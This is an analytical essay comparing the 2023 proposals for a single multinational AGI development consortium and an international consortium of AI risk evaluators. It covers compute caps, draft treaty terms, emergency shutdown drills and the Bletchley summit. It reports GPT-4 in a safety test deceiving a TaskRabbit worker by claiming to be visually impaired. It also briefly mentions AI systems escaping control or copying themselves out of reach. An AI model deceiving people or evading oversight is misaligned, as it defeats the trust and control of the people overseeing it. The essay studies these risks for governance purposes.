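# The late-2023 proposals for a multinational AI development consortium and an international consortium of AI risk evaluators

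## What was proposed in late 2023, and by whom?

In October 2023, two groups of researchers published opposite designs for an international body to manage the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a research institution supported by its member states. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Only MAGIC would be allowed to build the most advanced AI, and its members would ban such work everywhere else.

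Ross Gruetzemacher and more than a dozen co-authors proposed the other design in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023). Their consortium of evaluators would bring together AI developers, independent testers and governments. Companies would continue to build advanced systems, while the consortium would organise the testing, set standards for it and coordinate the response when a test found something dangerous.

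The two proposals differ on when to step in. The MAGIC paper proposes forbidding dangerous systems before anyone builds them, since they probably could not be made safe afterwards. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors want to test systems as developers build them, and they accept that some dangerous abilities will come to light only then. The choice between the proposals depends largely on whether tests can catch dangers early enough to act on them, and whether a worldwide ban could hold.

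Both groups thought it dangerous that companies could train and release powerful systems with so little oversight, and expected those systems to grow quickly. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors cited a forecast that within 18 months some organisations would have the computing resources to train systems up to a hundred times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

### From an essay to a draft treaty

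The idea behind MAGIC had been in print since April 2023, when the Financial Times published Ian Hogarth's *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI*. Hogarth was an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. He wrote that these companies were racing towards AGI without knowing how to control it. To show how little they were spending on the problem, he reported that in 2021 the core laboratories together employed fewer than 100 people on alignment, the research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

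As a thought experiment, Hogarth described "The Island", a highly secure facility with no connection to outside networks, where experts would try to build what he called God-like AI. Governments would outlaw all other attempts, and a system could leave for commercial use only after its builders had proved it safe. Hogarth based the idea on biology, where governments control experiments that make viruses more dangerous far more tightly than they control new medicines. He also supported turning the leading companies into an organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory.

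In September, Miotti named the idea a "Multilateral AGI Consortium" in *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, an article for TIME magazine. He was then head of governance and strategy at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He called for the consortium to be backed by a worldwide limit on the computing power that anyone else could use to create an AI system, and urged the United States and Britain to launch it after the AI summit that Britain was to host in November. By Miotti's account, US President Joe Biden and UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had already discussed an international AI body in June, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted one.

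The full MAGIC proposal followed on 13 October, with "Multinational" replacing "Multilateral" in the name. Miotti's two co-authors, Hausenloy and Dennis, had written a working paper for the United Nations University in July on how the UN might help govern large general-purpose models. Dennis was later at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and led *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* with Hadrien Pouget. In the MAGIC proposal, Miotti, Hausenloy and Dennis deliberately did not address whether states would accept a moratorium or what laws would enforce it. They presented MAGIC as one possible arrangement and accepted that an international auditing body could work alongside it.

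Miotti addressed part of what was missing in work with Akash Wasil of Control AI, a campaigning organisation for which Miotti also worked. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), written for the governments about to meet at the British summit, combined MAGIC with a global cap on computing power. It also proposed that companies be required to show that a large system below the cap was safe before developing it. In November they published *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap*, which put the cap into legal form and would commit its parties to negotiate an agency for enforcement and research. Later revisions of both papers list only Miotti as author.

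The case for MAGIC is spread over several documents that differ in what would come first, so an objection to one version may not apply to another. The October proposal would introduce the consortium and the ban together, while the draft treaty would start with the ban and create the agency only after further negotiation.

Gruetzemacher, of Wichita State University and the research non-profit Transformative Futures Institute, posted the evaluators' paper on 22 October, nine days after the MAGIC proposal. He and his co-authors revised it twice, the second time on 6 November, after the summit. A shorter version, *An International Consortium for AI Risk Evaluations*, went to a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. They recommended modest steps, which were to collect comments from the people affected, do more research and hold workshops before writing a final proposal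 and seeking funding. They described their account of how the consortium would operate as far from exhaustive.

Three existing institutions recur as models in this debate. CERN, which Miotti traces to a 1952 agreement among 11 countries, does fundamental physics research for its member states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, monitors nuclear material so that states cannot secretly divert it to weapons. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well states oversee them. Miotti and Wasil call MAGIC a "CERN for AI", although CERN has never had a monopoly on physics research, and MAGIC would be more like the IAEA in policing everyone else. The evaluators' consortium, which would set standards and certify testers, is closer to ICAO.

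### The terms both sides use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) used the term for highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models", and for some narrower systems that could do comparable harm. In autumn 2023 that meant models such as GPT-4. The frontier moves every time a company releases a more capable model, so a rule for frontier AI covers different systems from one year to the next.

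AGI is harder to define. Hogarth wrote that the term usually refers to a computer system that can generate new scientific knowledge and perform any task that humans can. The draft treaty requires only human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks, so a system could meet its definition well before it met Hogarth's. The definition matters for any plan to prohibit AGI because inspectors would have to recognise it, preferably before developers finished building it.

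MAGIC's supporters get around the difficulty by regulating an input, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOPS, which appears in Hogarth's essay, means operations per second and measures a machine's speed. Multiplying speed by time gives the total, so a data centre that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second (a one followed by 18 zeros) performs 10²⁴ operations in a million seconds, a little under 12 days.

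By Hogarth's figures, the compute used for the largest model rose a hundred-million-fold between 2012 and 2022, from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). The draft treaty would require states to prohibit AI systems above a moratorium threshold, initially set at 10²⁴ FLOP. Above a lower danger threshold, initially 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti and Wasil describe 10²⁴ FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022, so their cap would have limited companies to about the scale the largest models had already reached. The cap would also have needed regular revision because, as the treaty's text recognises, better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute.

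Gruetzemacher and his co-authors rely instead on evaluations, which they define as empirical assessments of a model's performance, capabilities or risks. They say the field avoids the word "testing" because engineers test a product against a specification and an intended purpose, and developers of general-purpose AI often ignore both. Evaluators must therefore look for abilities that nobody planned. One way to do this is red teaming, in which people try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system.

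Hogarth describes a safety test in which testers had GPT-4 ask a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a Captcha, the visual puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it was a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Evaluations are meant to reveal behavior like this, but OpenAI still released GPT-4, and in early 2023 no outside rule specified what a developer should do after such a result.

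The companies' own answer was the responsible scaling policy, in which a developer commits to add safeguards, or to stop, when its models reach stated levels of danger. Anthropic and ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested AI models, had proposed the idea shortly before the two consortium papers appeared. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* describes Anthropic's version as sorting models into numbered safety levels. The models of 2023 were at level 2. Anthropic had to test them for warning signs of level 3, and it committed to defining the warning signs of level 4 before training a level 3 model.

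The two groups disagreed sharply about these policies. Miotti and Wasil rejected them outright, mainly because they let a company carry on until someone shows that its model is dangerous. In other high-risk industries, the company must first show that its plans are safe. They added that nobody could enforce the policies, and that a company could set its own aside if it judged a competitor to be more reckless. The tests were also incomplete, since no one had a full list of dangerous abilities to test for. Even a test that worked would leave the company with a dangerous model and no proven way to make it safe.

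Miotti and Wasil went further, objecting that the policies did not require a company to say how it would respond to a dangerous finding. That objection looks overstated. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors read the same policies as naming the point at which a developer would stop scaling up or deploying its models, and Anthropic's commitment to define each level in advance fits their reading better. The complaint about enforcement is much harder to answer, because the policies were voluntary in 2023. The evaluators' consortium was proposed partly to strengthen them. It would certify outside testers, help manage the policies, and coordinate a joint response, such as a simultaneous pause by several developers, when an evaluation found a dangerous ability.

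### What governments agreed at Bletchley Park

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Miotti and Wasil had set out beforehand how they would grade it. An "insufficient" summit would endorse voluntary measures, leave companies to govern themselves and let scaling continue indefinitely. At an "adequate" one, governments would acknowledge a risk of human extinction and agree in principle to limit scaling, require proof of safety and make an international regime a priority. At an "excellent" one, they would accept concrete limits, commit to ending the race to AGI and recognise that work on an international organisation was urgent.

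On the first day, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They undertook to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, which might differ. The text does not mention extinction and sets no limit on scaling.

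On the second day, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a smaller group of ten countries and the EU went further and agreed with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to collaborate on testing the next generation of models. China was not in this group. Governments would ensure that external evaluations took place before and after release, and would work towards shared standards. The plan contained no penalties and let each government act according to its circumstances.

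The summit also commissioned a report on the state of the science, to be led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists bolder ideas as topics for later summits in South Korea and France. One was a rule that would presume some models dangerous until their developers proved them safe, and require that proof before deployment. Miotti and Wasil had asked for nearly the same rule, but wanted the proof before development began.

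On their scale, Bletchley was mostly "insufficient". Governments accepted no limit on scaling, even in principle, and companies took on no duty to prove anything. The label does not fit perfectly, because it also described a summit where governments failed to agree on common principles, and at Bletchley they agreed on some. Companies were also not left entirely to themselves. The UK government presented the testing plan as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies that make them. That fairly describes the intention, although participation remained voluntary.

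The summit came much closer to what Gruetzemacher and his co-authors wanted, with the large difference that governments, rather than a consortium, would lead the testing. Britain launched an AI Safety Institute to do this. The evaluators' paper had allowed for such an arrangement, noting that a British government taskforce seemed ready to take an active part in evaluations and that the consortium might end up in a supporting role. Ian Hogarth chaired the institute, which grew out of that taskforce. It would test models that companies continued to build, although seven months earlier Hogarth had imagined moving all such work to a single guarded site.

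## How would the single development consortium work?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution with four defining features. It would be exclusive, meaning no one else could legally build the most advanced AI. It would be safety-focused, putting a system's safety ahead of its power. It would be among the most secure sites on Earth. It would also be collective, with member states jointly supporting it and sharing what it produced.

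The authors expected exclusivity to help with recruitment, since MAGIC could offer computing resources and research that no other employer had. They compared MAGIC with CERN's Large Hadron Collider and with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, where scientists from many countries share a machine that no single country could easily copy. But CERN and ITER have few rivals because such machines cost so much. Several companies could already train frontier models in 2023, so MAGIC's monopoly would have to depend on the compute cap.

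### The order of research

MAGIC would require proof of safety before each increase in ability, whereas AI companies generally train a larger model and then find out what it can do. Its researchers would begin by experimenting with the largest models of the day, at the level of GPT-4. They would look for designs that were more interpretable, so that people could follow how a system reached its output, and bounded, so that people knew the limits of its abilities in advance. Their first goal would be a provably safe system that matched existing models. They would build more capable systems only after reaching that goal, and would do so slowly. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough. MAGIC would also constantly oversee its models and be able to abort training at signs of a dangerous ability.

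Hausenloy and colleagues chose this order because developers cannot tell what a model like GPT-4 can do by inspecting it. Such models are "black boxes", whose internal computations nobody fully understands. The paper quotes Anthropic's chief executive as saying that a developer has to release a model to a million people before discovering some of its abilities. If so, a company that trains a much larger model takes on more unforeseeable risks than researchers who change a model's design while holding its ability constant.

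Hausenloy and colleagues do not define what would count as proof that a system is safe. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil propose a looser standard, compelling evidence that the risk is below an acceptable level. Their model is nuclear regulation, where the US authorities aim to keep any cancer risk that a power plant adds for its neighbours below 0.1%. They suggest that a company might have to show a regulator convincing evidence that its system cannot deceive people autonomously, or that getting around its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. They do not say whether MAGIC would have to meet the same tests, and they acknowledge that AI experts do not yet know how to show that a system meets this standard.

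MAGIC could therefore have stalled at its first step, with nothing more capable than GPT-4. Its supporters would probably accept this, since they consider a stalled project far safer than a race. But they set no limit on how long it could stall, and only a discovery by MAGIC or by outside safety researchers, whose work they expected to continue, could end the delay.

Hausenloy and colleagues also describe a second sequence of work, which does not quite match the first. When discussing the benefits to members, they propose that MAGIC start with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, building on the achievements of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. General-purpose systems would come later, if researchers judged the technology safe enough. Separate teams could perhaps follow both sequences at once, and early results from narrow systems would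 give member states a reason to stay while the general-purpose work was on hold. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how MAGIC would divide its staff or computing power between the two.

### The safer designs and what became of them

The MAGIC proposal names two designs that the consortium might pursue. The first, Cognitive Emulation, came from Miotti's employer, Conjecture, so the choice was hardly independent. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) set the aim of building systems that would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Engineers would assemble a system from components that reproduced steps of human reasoning, rather than copy the brain's neurons. They would use as few black boxes as possible and track where each one was. Understanding the parts would let them predict what the whole system could do and keep it within roughly human limits.

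Conjecture admitted that this was a slower route to AGI. As an example, it cited Deep Blue, a chess program that needed a great deal of specialised human work and was far weaker than AlphaZero, which taught itself. The company withheld most technical details because other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could, so outsiders had little to assess. Even if the method worked, its safety argument would apply only to systems within the human range of ability. Conjecture hoped to use human-level systems to speed up research on controlling stronger ones.

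The other design is the Open Agency model, which Hausenloy and colleagues describe in one sentence without citing a source. Two proposals had similar names. In one, Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, suggested dividing a large task among separate AI systems. Some would propose plans, others would criticise them, and others would carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a fixed budget and deadline. People could read the plans and intervene between steps, whereas a single system's plans might be hidden. But Drexler also pointed out that the separate systems need not be any weaker, and that a very capable model could fill any of the roles. The design could therefore limit the damage an opaque model does without making the model easier to understand.

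In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, David Dalrymple (writing as davidad) proposed a more mathematical version. People would first agree on an explicit model of the relevant part of the world and on which outcomes were unacceptable. An AI system could then act only with a proof that those outcomes were sufficiently unlikely. Hausenloy and colleagues mention separating a system's model of the world from its planning and acting, which suggests they had Dalrymple's version in mind.

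The consortium's proponents wrote that they lacked substantial empirical support for safer architectures and could point only to a theoretical possibility. Their most general argument was that human beings are human-level systems that have not caused human extinction on their own. This shows that such systems can exist but gives engineers little idea of how to build one.

Three years later the evidence is not much better. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) placed Cognitive Emulation in the last of five phases, after new programming languages and other infrastructure. By August 2025 Conjecture was looking for partners for *Tactics*, a programming tool it called the foundation of Cognitive Emulation. In March 2026 Connor Leahy, who had founded and led the company, announced that it was winding down. He became US director of the campaign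 group ControlAI and briefs members of Congress on the case for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

Dalrymple's ideas received more funding. The British government-funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a programme around them, with a budget of £59 million according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical safety guarantees. Success was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a layer of checks that a system would have to pass before it could act.

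The programme has since changed course more than once. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million into mathematical tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judged that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. The programme now builds tools that let AI agents write software and prove that it meets its specification, with cybersecurity as the first application.

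This work could help a future MAGIC trust what an AI system produces without understanding the system. A small, reliable program checks the proof, regardless of how the AI found it. However, the guarantee covers only the particular firewall or control system, not the general-purpose model that wrote the code, which might still behave dangerously in other tasks. MAGIC's first step requires a general-purpose system at the level of GPT-4 with a proof that it is safe, which neither line of research had produced by late 2026.

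The two programmes' record does not show that such a system is impossible. Both were small compared with the commercial laboratories, which kept advancing during their work. Hausenloy and colleagues had predicted that safer designs would do badly in those conditions.

### The safety tax

Hausenloy and colleagues call this disadvantage a "safety tax", meaning the ability, speed or revenue that a developer gives up by choosing a safer design. A system with no internet connection can do less for its users, and one that relies less on black boxes gains less from additional computing power. Customers tend to buy the more capable product, so a company that chooses a safer design loses sales to competitors that do not, and with them the money it needs to stay at the frontier. Hausenloy and colleagues wrote that none of the safer designs they named could compete with black-box systems given more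 compute.

A monopoly would remove that pressure. MAGIC would have no competitor to lose customers to, so its researchers could spend years making a GPT-4-level system interpretable without falling behind. The argument is sound, but it supports a rule that binds every developer equally rather than a single developer in particular. Drug companies, for example, all pay for clinical trials and still compete. Miotti and Wasil rely on the same principle for systems between the danger threshold and the moratorium threshold, where any company could continue if it satisfied a regulator. The case for having only one builder above the moratorium threshold also depends on the belief that nobody yet knows how to satisfy a regulator there and that a mistake could be irreversible.

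Even with a monopoly, MAGIC would face some pressure to hurry. Member states would want the medical and economic benefits they had joined for, and a state outside the agreement might be building systems of its own. Better training methods would also let other developers do more with the compute they were still allowed to use. MAGIC could accept the safety tax only while the moratorium kept other developers well behind it.

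This is also why, under the proposal, MAGIC's safety research would be vetted before release. Suppose its researchers found a way to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller black box. Within MAGIC, that would be a safety advance because less of the system would be opaque. But another developer could apply the technique to its largest model and obtain a far more capable one. The technique would also weaken the compute cap.

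Vetting would apply even to findings that MAGIC shared with researchers in its own member states. This differs greatly from CERN, whose founding convention requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. If vetting kept research from outside scientists, they could not easily check claims that a system was safe, and mistakes that other laboratories would have caught might survive. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would do the vetting or how a scientist could appeal against a decision to withhold a result.

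### Guarding the facility

MAGIC would keep its sensitive systems on specialised, encrypted hardware with no connection to outside networks. Guards would patrol the site, and staff would pass biometric checks to enter. Scientists would work in separate groups, each knowing only what it needed for its task. They would undergo background checks and continued monitoring of their private lives, and could go to prison for revealing classified information. Miotti and Wasil also propose regular tests of the facility for weaknesses.

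Some of these measures fit poorly with other parts of the plan. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might run a "compute bank" for remote outside users, but isolation is supposed to prevent that kind of connection. MAGIC could run the bank on machines separate from its isolated systems, at some expense. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose that scientists sign non-compete clauses to stop them from doing similar work after they leave. If the moratorium held, member states would have little similar work to offer. The clauses would therefore matter most when a scientist moved to a country outside the agreement, where a court would be least likely to enforce them.

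The authors suggest a site in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the United States and China. They do not discuss whether Singapore could supply enough land and electricity. It restricted new data centres between 2019 and 2022 because of the resources they used, so it might have difficulty accommodating a facility that trains the world's largest models.

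Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, as evidence that a project of this size can keep secrets. They write that the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, although 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. The end date is wrong, because the US government announced the bomb in August 1945, after destroying Hiroshima, and published an official technical history within days. Until then, most of the American public knew nothing about the project, and most of the workers who built and ran its plants didn't know what the plants were for.

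The Soviet Union, however, knew a great deal. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium weapon. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, also worked there and passed on information independently. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Fuchs did not confess until 1950. He had passed security checks, and dividing the work into compartments did little to limit what he could learn because his job gave him access to the central design.

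This history counts against the comparison with the Manhattan Project. A treaty would make MAGIC's existence public, but MAGIC would still need to keep its models and methods from well-funded intelligence services. The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets from such services, even though it belonged mainly to one country, at war, working with a close ally. MAGIC would deliberately recruit from rival states, some of whose governments might ask their scientists to report home.

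Theft would also do more harm than it did to the Manhattan Project. Soviet scientists who had the bomb design still needed years to produce the plutonium. A trained AI model is a set of files, and a thief with enough suitable chips could run a copy almost immediately. The consortium could have better security than the Manhattan Project did, and isolated hardware would make large files harder to remove. But the most valuable secret might be a training method short enough for a scientist to remember.

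### The emergency halt

*Taking control* adds to the original proposal by having MAGIC maintain a system for stopping dangerous AI anywhere among its members. Miotti and Wasil call it a "kill switch", though it would consist mostly of people and procedures. It would have three stages.

The first is detection. Governments would keep a register of all AI development above a set amount of compute and employ a small team to watch for danger. The team could monitor large data centres, audit AI facilities and speak directly to the researchers and executives building the systems. Legally protected whistleblowers could also give it information. If the team concluded that the risk had passed a level agreed in advance, it would alert MAGIC and the responsible officials. They would then tell the developer, or the company supplying its computing power, to stop a training run or withdraw a model from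 use.

Officials would rehearse this every few months. In one suggested drill, they would imagine that a new way of prompting ChatGPT let users carry out highly dangerous cyberattacks, then contact OpenAI and arrange to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The drill would measure how long a shutdown took and might expose simple failures, such as an official not knowing whom to call.

This is the most practical part of the design. Miotti and Wasil wanted one major country to set it up first, so a government could start without waiting for a treaty or for MAGIC. It would work best on models that run on a company's own servers, where the company can cut off access. Officials could not recall copies of a model that a developer had already published for download, or of a system that had copied itself to computers they did not know about.

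Detecting dangerous abilities is a deeper weakness. Miotti and Wasil give as examples a system that can develop biological weapons or escape human control, and officials would need some way to recognise these abilities. Yet they rejected responsible scaling policies partly because tests are incomplete. Monitoring and whistleblowers would help, but detection would still depend considerably on the evaluations that Miotti and Wasil distrust.

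### Who would decide?

Hausenloy and colleagues describe the consortium's guards in more detail than its governing body. They give no voting rules, budget or number of staff. The selection process for scientists would weigh expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international representation, but the proposal does not specify who would run it. Many states could take part in the moratorium while far fewer had access to the most advanced research. The proposal does not specify which states would have that access, and so who would control the consortium.

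The proposal's most important gap is who would decide when MAGIC could expand its work. Miotti and Wasil write that MAGIC could develop powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that this was safe. They do not say which leaders, how many would have to agree, or what would happen if the leaders wanted to proceed and the scientists objected. It is also unclear who could halt a training run inside MAGIC, since MAGIC would both maintain the emergency system and operate the most powerful models. Nor do they settle who would have the final say over the moratorium threshold, which MAGIC would set but member states would meet each year to discuss changing.

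Better mathematics would not settle these questions, because a proof of safety shows that a system meets a written specification under certain assumptions about the world, and somebody has to choose both. Ammann observes that as automated proof improves, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must examine with particular care. Her programme treats the choice of acceptable risk as a separate research problem, which includes how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Governments with very different tolerance for risk would have to agree on a specification before MAGIC's scientists could prove that any system met it.

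## How would advanced AI development elsewhere be stopped?

MAGIC's monopoly would depend on the cap on training compute. Hausenloy and colleagues chose compute because governments can find and count the thousands of specialised chips that developers need to train a frontier model, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Enforcement would start with cloud-computing companies applying a legal limit. States would also inspect one another and eventually control the supply of chips.

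### From a legal limit to control of chips

Each member state would make it illegal to train a model with more than a set amount of compute, and would order the cloud providers on its territory to refuse larger runs. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would require no new monitoring within a country. Almost all AI companies use a cloud provider, and these providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons and to check that customers follow their terms of service.

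Relying on cloud providers to enforce the rule seems optimistic. A provider's bills record how many chips a customer rented and for how long. That is enough to calculate the most compute the customer could have used, but not to tell whether the customer was training a model or running one for users. A customer could also split a training run between two providers. Some of the largest developers, such as Google, own their data centres and would be enforcing the rule against themselves, so a government would have to inspect them directly.

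States would then have to convince one another that they were enforcing the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues don't work out a procedure for this, but they compare it to proposals for an "IAEA for AI", whose inspectors would examine hardware, possibly inside data centres, or test finished models.

To sustain the ban, members would also track AI accelerators, the specialised chips used to train large models, such as Nvidia's H100. In 2023 most companies in the world could buy these chips, and nobody tracked where they went. Members would create a "chip directory" and impose export controls on the chips, their design blueprints and the equipment needed to make them. The controls would apply to states outside the agreement, partly to press them to join, and to members that broke it. Hausenloy and colleagues cited compute policy researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that fewer than 100 organisations,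 and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model. They expected this number to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful.

Miotti and Wasil suggested a timetable. One major country, probably the United States or Britain, would impose a national cap by executive order. Another summit, six months after Bletchley, would consider a treaty, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, did not consider such a treaty.

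### Where the limit would fall

Hausenloy and colleagues suggested two thresholds. A developer above the "Frontier Threshold" would face closer monitoring, strict reporting and regular audits by its own government. Training above the higher "Horizon Threshold" would be illegal by default. They proposed 10²⁴ FLOP for the Horizon Threshold in a footnote, but gave no figure for the Frontier Threshold.

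*An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* uses the same structure, with a danger threshold of 10²¹ FLOP and a moratorium threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. Projects between the two would need safeguards, which could include information security, risk assessment and outside auditing. The treaty would not restrict projects below the danger threshold, although states could add their own rules.

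For the kind of model behind a chatbot, a simple formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

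Meta's largest Llama 2 model, released in July 2023, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which requires about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. This is just below the moratorium threshold, so the model would be legal, but it is 840 times the danger threshold, so the model would need to satisfy a regulator. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which requires about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 38 times the moratorium threshold.

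The amount of training text matters as much as the size of the model. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the version with 70 billion parameters took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be illegal, even though the Llama 2 model of the same size would be legal. The version with 8 billion parameters took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly as much as that Llama 2 model.

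GPT-4 probably already exceeded the moratorium's compute limit when the limit was proposed. OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the limit. MAGIC's researchers were to begin with models at GPT-4's level, and the moratorium would have prevented anyone else from training one. The draft treaty prohibits possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them so, read literally, it would have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

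Miotti and Wasil give several reasons for choosing 10²⁴. A 1998 extrapolation suggested that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s, GPT-4 did very well on professional exams, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within a few years. These reasons support caution, but not that particular number. Miotti and Wasil also get the trade-off backwards, writing that a threshold set too low could let others build AGI and that one set too high would delay safe work.

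### What the treaty would require of states

Under Article V, states would report where they had large concentrations of advanced hardware and how much was there. The reporting procedure would have to let others verify the declared sites and detect secret ones. The treaty doesn't explain how self-reporting could reveal a site that a state chose to hide. States would promise only to negotiate a protocol for independent investigators, so the treaty could take effect before any investigator had the right to enter a site.

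The treaty defines advanced hardware as chips that can be used to build systems above the danger threshold. This definition is broad. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit number format common in training, and at the 40% or so of that speed that developers often achieve, one H100 would pass 10²¹ FLOP in about a month. Only "large concentrations" would have to be reported, but the treaty doesn't define "large".

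The treaty's wording could also cause a smaller problem, because it counts only 32-bit operations, while developers now do most of their training in faster 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of the work in a modern training run. Negotiators could fix this with a rule for converting between formats.

Under Article III, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold. A future international agency would take over adjusting the thresholds. It could lift the moratorium if it obtained "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that exceeds people in most or all domains). Because the agency would also do the research, it would be judging its own work.

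The treaty sets no deadline for creating the agency, and Article III has no voting rule for revising the threshold in the meantime. If revisions required unanimity, one state could keep the threshold unchanged while training methods improved.

### How fast the limit would have to fall

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it falls tenfold in about 27 months. A developer who needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model in October 2023 would need only 10²⁴ by January 2026, and could then legally train a model as capable as those the ban was meant to prevent.

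*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares that estimate with two others from 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about threefold, after allowing for cheaper hardware and price competition.

Other recent estimates are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that ability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

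C = k log F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is its training compute, k is how much ability additional compute brings, and b is the quality of the training method. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, since Meta had trained the models within each family in the same way. On average, k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The compute needed to reach a given C therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. This result depends heavily on k, and estimates from the three families ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

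In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for halting the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, tracked the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far and found that the compute required halved about every two months.

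The differences become large when compounded. The last column below gives the calculated level to which the limit would have to fall after three years to prevent the abilities that 10²⁴ FLOP could produce at the start.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Equivalent limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | about 3× | 27 months | 4 × 10²² FLOP |
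| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 15 months | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 12 months | 10²¹ FLOP |
| MIRI, 2025 | 60× | 7 months | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

At tenfold a year, the moratorium threshold would fall in three years to where the danger threshold began. The figure in the last row is hard to take literally, because progress would probably be slower under a moratorium. Developers often catch up by distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. If nobody outside MAGIC could train larger models, these gains would gradually run out.

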